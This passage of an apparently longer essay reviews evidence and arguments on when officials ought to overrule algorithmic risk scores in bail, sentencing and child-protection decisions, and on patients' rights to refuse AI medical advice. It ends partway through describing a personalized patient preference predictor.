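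*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) explains how a further formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendation is either a signature bond, which lets the person leave without paying, or cash bail, which requires a deposit. The formula depends on the county's resources and on how much misbehaviour the county is willing to risk. The recommendation therefore includes a moral judgement about how much risk justifies demanding money from someone who has not been convicted.

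The predictions are better than chance but far from certain. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools whose AUC, a common measure of predictive power, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. An AUC of 0.7 means that, given one person who went on to break the rules and one who didn't, the tool gives the rule-breaker the higher score about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of these tools are older statistical formulas that use only a few facts, although people often call them AI.

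The best-known tool for child protection is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, introduced in 2016. When somebody calls the hotline, the software searches county databases for the family's history, including earlier reports, time in jail and use of public services. It then shows the screener a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the agency is to remove the child from home within two years. The software doesn't use what the caller said, so the screener has to weigh the allegation separately.

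Screeners can overrule most scores on their own. If the score is 18 or higher, however, the default is to investigate, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case. Later versions of the rule also depend on the children's ages. The score affects only the decision to investigate, and removing a child requires further steps.

Both tools predict an imperfect proxy for the outcome of interest. The PSA uses arrests to measure crime, as such tools usually do, although the two are not the same. Allegheny's developers wanted to predict harm to children but used removals from the home, which the agency itself carries out.

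### When overruling helps

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example that researchers still use. A formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday night, but someone who knows that he broke his leg that morning should ignore the formula. No formula can include every such event, so a person will sometimes know better. But Meehl also thought that people see such exceptions far too often, and that they would do better on the whole by sticking to the formula.

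Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express a similar idea in symbols. The software's prediction is f(X), where X is the recorded facts. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information that only the judge can see, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse, and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness. Overruling makes predictions more accurate when U improves the judge's predictions more than ε and her inconsistent use of X worsen them.

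In an invented example, a judge hears 100 cases, and the software's recommendation is right in 80 of them. In four of the 20 it gets wrong, the judge knows a solid fact that shows the error. In ten other cases, she has only an impression, perhaps from the way the defendant stands. If her impressions are worthless, the software is right in about eight of those ten, as it is overall.

| What the judge does | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Right decisions |
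|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrules | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrules only on solid facts | 4 | 0 | 84 |
| Overrules on facts and impressions | 6 | 8 | 78 |

If a judge overrules n recommendations and the software was wrong in a share p of them, the number of right decisions changes by np − n(1 − p), or n(2p − 1). It rises only if p is more than a half. The judge in the last row overruled 14 recommendations, and the software was wrong in six of those cases, or 43%. That is more than double its usual error rate, so she had some ability to spot its mistakes, but her overrides still reduced the number of right decisions by two.

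The calculation assumes all mistakes are equally bad. If they aren't, overruling the software is worthwhile when p times the harm of the software's mistake exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of the judge's.

In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study a more complete handover, in which a person either decides a case herself or gives it to software and doesn't review the result. She and the software have different information about each case. She sorts cases into the categories she can tell apart, and hands over the cases in a category if the software's average error there is smaller than hers.

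The paper's worked example is a table of 16 equally likely cases. The number in each cell is the right answer for that case, such as the highest price a shopper should pay for something. The person knows only which row a case is in, and the software receives only the column. The penalty for a wrong answer is the square of its distance from the right one.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
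|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Row 4** | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

In row 3 the person is always right, because every answer is 40. In each of the other rows, her best guess is the average, 12, and her average loss is 272. Software designed for all 16 cases guesses the average of each column. Its average losses in the four rows are 70, 78, 590 and 70, so she decides row 3 herself and leaves the others to the software. Their combined average loss is 54.5.

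They can do much better if the designer knows that she will keep row 3. The designer can then ignore row 3 when working out the software's answers, and the average loss falls to about 5.3. The redesigned software would do badly on its own, because it would get most of row 3 wrong, but it works far better in combination with her decisions. In a court, this would mean fitting a risk tool to the cases that judges will actually leave to it.

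Judges differ from the people in this model because they see the score before they decide. Greenwood and colleagues also assume that the person knows whether she or the software does better in each category, but research on bail suggests that many judges don't know this.

### What happens when bail judges overrule

It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to detain someone, because a person in jail can't miss court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They can't assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that isn't in the data.

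In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using bail cases from New York City. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The lenient judges released some people whom stricter judges would have jailed, so the researchers could observe what happened after their release.

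Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount that the researchers trained a model and simulated its release decisions. Following the model could have cut crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so high-risk people arrested for something minor often went free. A model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that much of the problem was inconsistency.

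In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overruled 54% of those recommendations and 12% of its recommendations to release.

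A judge might overrule the software because she wants to release more people, not because she disagrees about who is risky. To remove this difference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the software at her own release rate:

ΔM = M(judge) − M(software)

M is the share of released defendants who miss court or face a new arrest. If a judge releases 83% of defendants, M(software) is the share the researchers would expect if the software released the 83% with the lowest scores. A positive ΔM means the judge chose worse than the software would have. The researchers used the results of judges who released nearly everyone to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, which they could do because the city assigned cases to judges almost at random.

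On average, ΔM was 2.4 percentage points. The city's judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released broke the rules. Out of every 100 defendants, about 13 were released and broke the rules, compared with about 11 if the software had chosen whom to release. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the software, and that 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 69% figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Their abstract for the *Review of Economic Studies* also includes the 90% figure.

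The detained defendants may even have been less risky than the released ones. The researchers estimate that if the judges had released everybody, 14.7% would have broken the rules. For that to be true, only about 9% of the detained defendants could have broken them. The 9% is rough, because a small error in the 14.7% would change it a lot.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the software. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues, so their advantage came from which cases they chose. Weaker judges were more likely to detain defendants with an address in another state, although this is a weak predictor of risk. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after someone else on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence. Experience didn't predict which judges did well, but former police officers were less likely to.

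In a survey, the better judges gave more weight than the weaker ones to mental health, drug use and money, and less to demographic factors such as race. Policy Research Associates found that pretrial tools predicted equally well whether or not defendants had mental or substance use disorders, and advise courts not to overrule a score on those grounds. Judges can still use this information without detaining anybody. The better judges in the city were much more likely to release people on conditions such as treatment or counselling, which is close to what Policy Research Associates recommend.

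The city's judges also had little chance to discover a decisive fact that the risk score didn't account for. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. Judges who spent half an hour with each defendant might do better. Giving only the best judges the power to overrule the score would be hard, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify who the best are.

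### The Dane County trial

Dane County compared judges' decisions with and without the software in a randomised trial. For two and a half years, half of the eligible defendants had a PSA report printed for their first court appearance, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019) by county official Colleen Clark-Bernhardt. The court commissioners who preside at these hearings don't have to follow the recommendation, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

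Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge and PSA disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Seeing the PSA made judges agree with it somewhat more often, but it didn't measurably improve their decisions. The researchers could test this because random assignment should give both halves of the trial about the same share of people who would behave well if released on a signature bond. If one half has three more people per hundred who received a signature bond and behaved well, it must have about three fewer who would have behaved well but had to post cash bail. The researchers can count the first group, so they can compare unnecessary cash bail between the halves even though nobody can observe it directly.

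The PSA alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who didn't need it. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judges. These results are based on interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found signs that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, which would widen an existing difference.

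Judges did better than the software in Dane County and worse in the mid-Atlantic city, but the two studies used different tests as well as different tools and courts. The Dane County test counted unnecessary bail, which was bound to put the PSA at a disadvantage because it recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25%. In the mid-Atlantic study, Angelova and colleagues had the software release exactly as many people as each judge did, so their test measured how well it ranked defendants, not the threshold its designers had chosen. A tool that ranks defendants well could easily pass that test and still fail the one in Dane County by recommending bail too often.

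### Whether officials defer to the software

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges defer too much to risk scores, a tendency called automation bias. If anything, judges overrule the scores so often that the tools have had little effect.

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed how they set bail, but that the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates became a little more common, and crime by people awaiting trial didn't fall. The same law changed other parts of the justice system, so the score's effect is hard to isolate.

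A recommendation can affect judges' decisions even when a risk score alone does not. Kentucky's judges already saw risk scores before June 2011, but from then on they also received a recommendation for cases below a cut-off, according to *Algorithmic Help* in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (2023). In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more likely in borderline cases. She suggests that recommendations change what a judge risks by making a decision. A judge who releases somebody against the software's advice may be blamed if that person commits a crime, while one who followed the advice has an excuse.

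Judges' behavior around elections gives some support to this explanation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. These judges seem to have followed the recommendations more to protect themselves than because they trusted the software.

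Some deference is reasonable. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing where the prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail and the defence wanted a signature bond. The official called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favoured the signature bond. If the arguments on each side are balanced, a tool that predicts slightly better than chance is a sensible tie-breaker. Deference becomes a problem when an official has a good reason to disagree and keeps quiet.

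### Screeners who distrusted faulty scores

A computer fault in Allegheny County let researchers test for automation bias. For a time, the screening tool calculated some scores from incorrect inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

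The screeners' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when closing the case required a supervisor's approval. They probably noticed that the score didn't fit what the caller had told them or what was in the family's file.

The study avoids the selective labels problem, because the researchers could recalculate a score without knowing what later happened to the child. It shows that screeners can often sense when software has malfunctioned, but it doesn't show that they improve on a correctly calculated score.

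For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of Allegheny's screening decisions and interviewed the people who made them. If the tool had decided alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Under the screeners' decisions, the gap was nine points. Screeners said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for factors they knew the tool couldn't take into account.

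The county never intended the tool to decide alone, so the 20-point gap is hypothetical. A smaller gap is not necessarily better, since the agency may have overlooked some Black children who needed help. The results on accuracy were mixed and depended on the measure used. Still, there is good reason to distrust part of the larger gap. Families who use public services leave more records in the county's databases than families who can pay for private help, so poverty can raise a family's score even when the child is in no greater danger.

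*Better Together?* (2025), by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, describes a field experiment with a similar tool in Colorado. For a random selection of reports, the workers deciding whether to investigate could see a risk score. Children in those reports later had fewer hospital visits for injuries than children in the other reports. An early version of the paper estimated the reduction at about a third, but serious injuries are rare, so the true effect could be quite different.

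The workers achieved this without following the scores closely. Their notes suggest that having a score let them pay more attention to other details of the report. If so, a tool can improve decisions even when people often depart from its recommendations, and how often they follow them is a poor measure of its value. The injury records are also some of the best evidence on outcomes, because doctors record injuries whether or not the agency investigates.

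### Why the two sets of findings differ

One reason is that screeners have more useful information of their own. They have just heard about a bruise or an empty fridge, while the Allegheny tool uses nothing from the call. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city mostly read the same page of facts that the software had used, plus a few others such as the defendant's address. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's terms, screeners have a large U, while those judges had a small U and a large ε.

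Researchers also see different outcomes for court and child-protection decisions. Courts record whether a released defendant appears. When a screener closes a case, nobody may ever learn whether the child was safe, and if she opens one, the investigation can itself lead to the removal that the tool was predicting. A study that treats removal as the correct answer will therefore tend to make the tool look good, because removal partly reflects the agency's own habits.

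The studies of judges and screeners also define success differently. Angelova and colleagues measured misconduct at a fixed release rate, Cheng and colleagues measured a racial gap, and Grimon and Mills measured injuries. An official could do well on one measure and badly on another. For instance, research by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, found that Virginia judges who departed from a sentencing tool's advice gave lighter sentences to some groups but tended to give Black defendants longer ones. Human discretion narrowed a racial gap in Allegheny and probably widened one in Virginia, so there is little reason to expect the same effect everywhere.

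### Overruling on grounds of value

All these comparisons need a standard of success, and an official may overrule a score because she rejects that standard. The judge who overruled 14 recommendations, for example, ended up with 78 right decisions instead of 80. Suppose that the six mistakes she corrected would each have kept somebody in jail needlessly, and that the eight she added each led to a missed court date. If a needless stay in jail is twice as bad as a missed court date, she prevented 12 units of harm and caused eight, so her overrides reduced the total harm even though she made fewer right decisions.

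Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this idea to the Dane County data. They calculated how bad unnecessary cash bail would have to be, compared with wrongly giving someone a signature bond, for the judges' decisions to be clearly better than the PSA's. The threshold was 1.63 times as bad for missed court dates but only 0.35 times as bad for violent crime, so for violent crime the judges' decisions were clearly better even if unnecessary bail was much less serious than wrongly releasing someone. Below those thresholds, the data weren't sufficient to determine which was better.

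A value-based override is easiest to call a mistake in bail decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who released a father because his children needed him might have acted kindly, but she departed from her legal task. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge may have made no error in predicting risk. They tested for this by using other definitions of misconduct and comparing groups of defendants, and the results were similar.

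Sentencing is different because judges may legitimately consider blame and mercy along with risk. Age is the clearest example. Young people reoffend more often, so a risk tool gives them higher scores, but many people think a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old who committed the same crime. Age was one predictor of when Virginia's judges were more lenient than the tool advised. A researcher who counted only reoffending would record many of those sentences as errors, even though the judges may have understood the risk correctly.

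Overrides are still open to criticism. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) used the same bail data as Kleinberg and colleagues but assumed much less about what judges wanted. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, he found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm's decisions only where judges made such mistakes improved on the judges alone. Whether to replace every decision depended on how one weighed jail against misconduct. So some overrides are errors under a wide range of values, while others are errors only if one accepts the software's aim.

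Officials could make it easier to tell factual reasons from value judgments by writing down why they overruled a score. If a judge's reason is factual, such as a new job that the database doesn't show, researchers can later check whether such defendants did better than their scores predicted. If the reason is a value, such as mercy toward the young, researchers can at least check whether the judge applies it consistently. A judge who shows mercy to young white defendants but not to young Black ones can't justify that mercy by citing their youth.

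### Why a person should decide at all

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that someone facing life in prison deserves a decision from a person who understands what is at stake for that particular life, however accurate the software is. She thinks handing the decision to software fails to respect the defendant, even if human experts would have agreed with the result. She thinks it also harms the judge, who gives up some of her own capacity for moral judgement.

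If Susienka is right, comparing error rates will never settle whether judges should keep the final say. But in the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided before they had seen the defendant, who then appeared by video from jail. Although a person made those decisions, it is hard to believe that many defendants felt understood. Her argument therefore supports longer hearings at least as much as it supports letting judges overrule the score.

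It also has a drawback, which her argument doesn't remove. If human decisions lead to more needless detention, people are jailed for the sake of a form of respect that they might gladly have given up. The case for a human decision is probably strongest in sentencing, where the judge also expresses a community's blame, and weaker for a bail decision that depends mostly on whether someone will turn up in court.

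American law has moved some way towards requiring a human decision. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret, and that the scores described groups of people instead of him.

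In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain the score must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies have raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders.

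The ruling makes judges responsible for their sentences, but it is fairly easy to comply with. The judge who sentenced Loomis said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and nobody could prove otherwise. Judges also receive warnings to be careful with scores, but no guidance on how far to adjust a particular one. European courts have faced a similar difficulty in deciding when a person's involvement in an automated decision is more than a formality.

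### How much room to leave

Even an organisation that cares only about accuracy may have to allow some overruling, because people might otherwise refuse to use the software. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to predict students' test scores, paid them for accuracy, and let them choose between their own judgement and an imperfect model. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. About three quarters chose it when they could adjust each prediction slightly, and they earned more as a result.

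People wanted some control over the model's predictions, but how much they had made little difference. They were nearly as willing to use the model when they could change its predictions by two percentile points as when they could change them by ten. This suggests a court could restrict overruling without losing its judges' cooperation. For instance, it might let judges overrule only when they can name a fact the software didn't have, which is the policy that produced 84 right decisions in the earlier example.

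Judges can't make such small adjustments in bail decisions, because they either release a defendant or don't. They also have legal authority and professional pride, which participants in an online forecasting task do not. Allegheny's rule is a closer model, since it leaves screeners free to decide in most cases and adds a check when the score is very high. When the software produced faulty scores, screeners still sought approval to overrule it if they thought it was wrong.

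A required approval can also push decisions in one direction. In the mid-Atlantic city, court staff needed a supervisor's agreement before they could recommend overruling the software. They recommended overruling it in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Allegheny requires approval only when a screener wants to close a high-scoring case, so its rule favours investigation. When officials decide which overrides need permission, they make a moral choice about which mistakes to prefer. Allegheny's choice may be right if missing an abused child is much worse than investigating a safe family.

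## Patients who refuse a machine's advice about their own treatment

A patient who rejects a computer's advice about her own cancer bears most of the consequences herself, whereas a bail judge who overrules a risk score leaves them to the defendant and the public. Her refusal also doesn't push anyone else down a ranking, as moving a patient up the list for livers does. She therefore probably has the strongest claim to be free to override a system. But refusing a machine's advice can mean several things, and some of them take up other people's time or money.

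### A ranking by survival alone

The main example in McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) is Watson for Oncology, a system IBM sold to cancer doctors. It read a patient's records and sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), ranking them by how long patients survived free of disease. IBM has since sold most of its Watson health business, but any system that ranks treatments by one fixed outcome raises the same problem.

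Suppose Omar and Ruth have the same cancer and the same two treatment options. Intensive chemotherapy would give either of them 24 months of life with constant nausea and exhaustion, while a gentler treatment would give 15 fairly comfortable months (these numbers are invented). Each patient says how much a month on the intensive treatment is worth compared with a comfortable one.

| | Omar | Ruth |
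|---|---|---|
| Worth of a month on intensive chemotherapy | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Value of intensive chemotherapy (24 months) | 21.6 | 12 |
| Value of the gentler treatment (15 months) | 15 | 15 |
| Better treatment | intensive | gentler |

Ranking the treatments by survival puts intensive chemotherapy first for both Ruth and Omar. That order suits Omar, but it should be reversed for Ruth and for anyone else who values a month on intensive chemotherapy at less than 15/24, or 0.625, of a comfortable month. Better medical predictions wouldn't necessarily help. If the intensive treatment turned out to give 28 months, Ruth would value them at 14 comfortable months, which is still less than 15.

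McDougall fears a return to paternalism, in which doctors decide what is good for patients without asking them, but with the computer in the doctor's place. A patient and her doctor could still discuss the machine's ranked list of treatments, but McDougall argues that the patient's values should produce the ranking. She thinks the patient has too small a role if her values come in only as a reaction to a finished list.

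Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, thinks the threat is negligible if the software only advises and the doctor knows what values it contains. He points out that a textbook can contain the same values, since one that recommends strict blood sugar control despite the risk of low blood sugar makes the same trade-off as an insulin program with that aim. He is right that a ranking alone doesn't force a treatment on Ruth. But a doctor who reads green as "best" instead of "longest" may never mention that she could choose more comfort over extra months of life.

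McDougall proposes "value-flexible" software, which would take account of each patient's goals before ranking treatments. She thinks it could improve on ordinary practice, because many doctors don't consistently ask patients what matters to them.

But the software would need more than one number from each patient. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes Alice, who would put up with chemotherapy only if it let her live to see her granddaughter. If Ruth had a grandchild due in 18 months, she might choose the intensive treatment, because with the gentler one she would die three months before the birth. The paper also warns doctors against following a system just because its objective matches the patient's wishes. Software that maximises years of life could still recommend comfort care for Alice if it predicted that chemotherapy would add too little time.

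### What exactly the patient refuses

Ruth might refuse the recommendation, the machine's involvement in her care, or the use of her data.

Refusing a machine's recommendation is the easiest choice for a patient to defend. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, which discusses AI in the National Health Service, explains that patients may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of the software that recommended it. But they can't insist on a particular treatment, because doctors decide which options to offer.

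The law is less clear on whether patients can refuse the machine's involvement. The same source finds it unclear whether a patient could stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse her tissue slides, since professionals have traditionally decided how to process samples. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, neither the European Union nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises a patient's right to avoid automated medical decisions.

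A patient also can't refuse software she doesn't know about. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* reports that Italy has required doctors since 2025 to tell patients whenever AI is used in their care. But doctors can tell patients about AI without asking for their consent. *Regulating the drafting fiction* compares official guidance on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Australian guidance accepts a poster in the waiting room as disclosure, whereas a checklist from the Canadian province of Saskatchewan calls for express written consent.

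Patients may also object to how their data is used. Ruth may be happy for software to read her scan inside the hospital but not for an outside company to keep her records. In 2025 researchers led by the Danish ethicist Thomas Ploug called for a right to refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*. This right might cover software that looks for signs of depression in someone's social media posts.

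Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, advise doctors to find out what a patient means by refusing AI before agreeing or disagreeing. They think her claim is strong when she wants to keep her data private or have a person review the result, and weaker when she wants the hospital to provide staff and equipment for a separate service without AI.

### Ploug and Holm's right to refuse

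Ploug and his colleague Søren Holm proposed in 2020 that patients should have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They gave three main grounds:

- Doctors help patients to work out what they want and to act on it.
- AI systems can be biased, and their reasoning can be hard to inspect.
- Patients may have rational concerns about what AI will do to health care and society.

Hatherley distinguishes two versions of the right to refuse. The weak version applies only to diagnosis or planning that AI carries out alone, while the strong version applies to any AI involvement. *Data over dialogue* (2025) explains that the concern about society supports the strong version, because it covers the whole health system, not just the patient's own treatment. Someone who fears that a few companies will control diagnosis has a reason to object even if her doctor checks every result.

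A concern counts as rational only if it comes with a consistent account of how society could end up in a bad state, and that account fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of informed people. Hatherley objects that such concerns would justify far too much. Many people have rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers limit which doctors and treatments patients can use, but that doesn't give each patient a right to be treated outside it. The test also seems out of place in medicine, where patients can refuse surgery without having to convince a panel that their reasons are sensible.

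In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) describe a narrower right than the strong version. They would let patients insist that doctors make the diagnosis and the treatment plan, but not that the hospital do without AI equipment. This answers part of Hatherley's objection that hospitals can't keep a second set of X-ray machines for people who object to software. But it is difficult to separate AI equipment from AI diagnosis, since a scanner may use AI both to sharpen an image and to mark a suspected tumour on it.

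### Costs to others, and comparisons with other tools

A Swedish trial of breast screening gives some idea of how much work radiologists could gain if patients refused to have software assess their scans. Normally two radiologists read each scan. The trial's software picked out the riskier scans for two readers and sent the rest to one. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists made 61,248 readings for about 53,000 women with the software, and 109,692 for about as many women without it, or roughly 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1. If a service screened 100,000 women and one in 20 refused the software, its radiologists would have to do about 4,600 more readings.

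A service could absorb that, but it would be harder if half the women refused or if radiologists were scarce. The extra work is therefore a reason to limit how much a hospital must provide, but not to ban refusal. Temsah and colleagues accept that a patient who refuses may have to wait longer for a review, but say that she should not face coercion or lose care she would otherwise receive. A longer wait is fair if fewer people are available to do the work, but it would be a penalty if the hospital added the delay to discourage her.

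Hatherley also compares software with other influences on a doctor's judgement, such as journals, the doctor's last 30 patients and, in a phrase he takes from the lawyer Glenn Cohen, "vague memories from a medical school lecture". Doctors have no duty to tell patients about all of these, so he finds it unclear why they should have to disclose their use of software. Without disclosure, patients would have little chance to refuse it. He also does not think patients' preferences are enough to create a duty to disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might want to know whether their doctor was gay, but the doctor would have no duty to tell them.

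Temsah and colleagues suggest a better comparison, with a trainee who takes part in an operation. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing whether a trainee will take part, because it affects who is responsible and how much they trust the team. Software that does much of the diagnostic work is more like the trainee, while software that finds a journal article for the doctor is more like a lecture the doctor half remembers.

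Ploug and Holm offer another reason to treat software differently from doctors. A patient can ask her doctor to think again, and the doctor may notice a mistake, but a fixed model given the same data will usually repeat its answer. This is a stronger argument for getting a second opinion from another source than for excluding the machine.

### When the machine is better than the doctor

Patients lose little by refusing AI when it is no better than a doctor, but recent results suggest that it is sometimes better. Radiologists in the Swedish trial found 29% more cancers with the software, without a significant rise in false alarms. In follow-up results from 2026, there were 1.55 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, which showed that the new method was no worse. The trial tested radiologists working with software, not software alone.

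Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported a much larger gap in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). Their system correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of a set of published cases, while experienced doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, and the cases were far harder than those in an ordinary clinic.

A system's better average performance weakens the medical case for refusing its advice, but patients still have the right to make a choice that others think foolish. Many respondents defended that right in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey. Averages can also mislead, and Temsah and colleagues note that patients from groups underrepresented in the training data may have good reason to doubt that a model works as well for them. Even if a system predicts survival better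 than any doctor, its predictions don't show how much Ruth minds nausea.

Care without AI may also get worse. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of patients before the change and 22% after it. The worry is that the doctors had lost some of their skill, though other things may have changed in the clinics too. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* argues that a right to refuse means something only if there is a clinically reasonable alternative. Keeping that alternative available might require doctors to practise regularly without the software.

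Ploug and Holm now think that refusing a machine's advice protects patients poorly. Refusing doesn't correct a faulty diagnosis, it deprives patients of the machine's benefits, and patients will be tempted to stop doing it as those benefits grow. Ploug and Holm propose a right to a second opinion, which could come from a separate AI system. They would also give patients a right to choose a fully automated diagnosis if it is likely to be better than one involving a doctor.

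A second system's usefulness depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two systems each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree in 82% of cases and are right in almost 99% of those. If they always make the same errors, they always agree, and the patient is no better off than with one. Two companies that train on similar records could easily build systems that make mostly the same errors.

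Most patients seem to want AI in a supporting role. Felix Busch and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 hospital patients in 43 countries. About 58% had a favourable view of AI in health care, and 73% wanted doctors to lead the decisions. *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports on older focus groups, whose participants wanted to be able to opt out and to correct the software when they thought it was wrong. Neither result shows how many patients would refuse an AI's advice, which Temsah and colleagues list as a question for future research.

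### Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

In a focus group described in *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales*, one participant considered whether to allow AI in the care of somebody who couldn't consent and might not have wanted it. The participant would reluctantly allow it if it could do something that no person could, but not if it only made things faster.

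When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, doctors usually ask relatives for a substituted judgement, meaning the decision the patient would have made. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which people said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and their chosen relatives or friends tried to guess their answers. The guesses were right 68% of the time. In an experiment that Peter Ditto and colleagues published in 2001, the guesses were no more accurate when older patients wrote down their wishes and discussed them with the person who would decide for them.

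Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want, find which characteristics (such as age or religion) went with which answers, and use a patient's characteristics to predict her wishes. Shalowitz and colleagues had already reported in 2007 that one simple rule predicted patients' wishes about as well as relatives did: give life-saving treatment if the patient has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards.

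Suppose 80 of every 100 patients with a certain profile would refuse a ventilator. A predictor that uses only the profile will predict refusal for all 100. It will be right more often than relatives usually are, but wrong about all 20 who want to live on a ventilator. Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) compared this to a legal puzzle, in which most people think a court shouldn't find someone liable merely because most people in his position did something wrong.

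Brian Earp and colleagues tried to meet this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Their predictor would work roughly as follows:

1. It would collect material about the individual patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records and earlier treatment decisions.
2. Engineers would use this material to train a language model further, so that its answers resembled hers.
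3. A doctor would describe her condition and the options, and the model would predict her choice.
4. Her relatives and doctors would consider the prediction when they made the decision.

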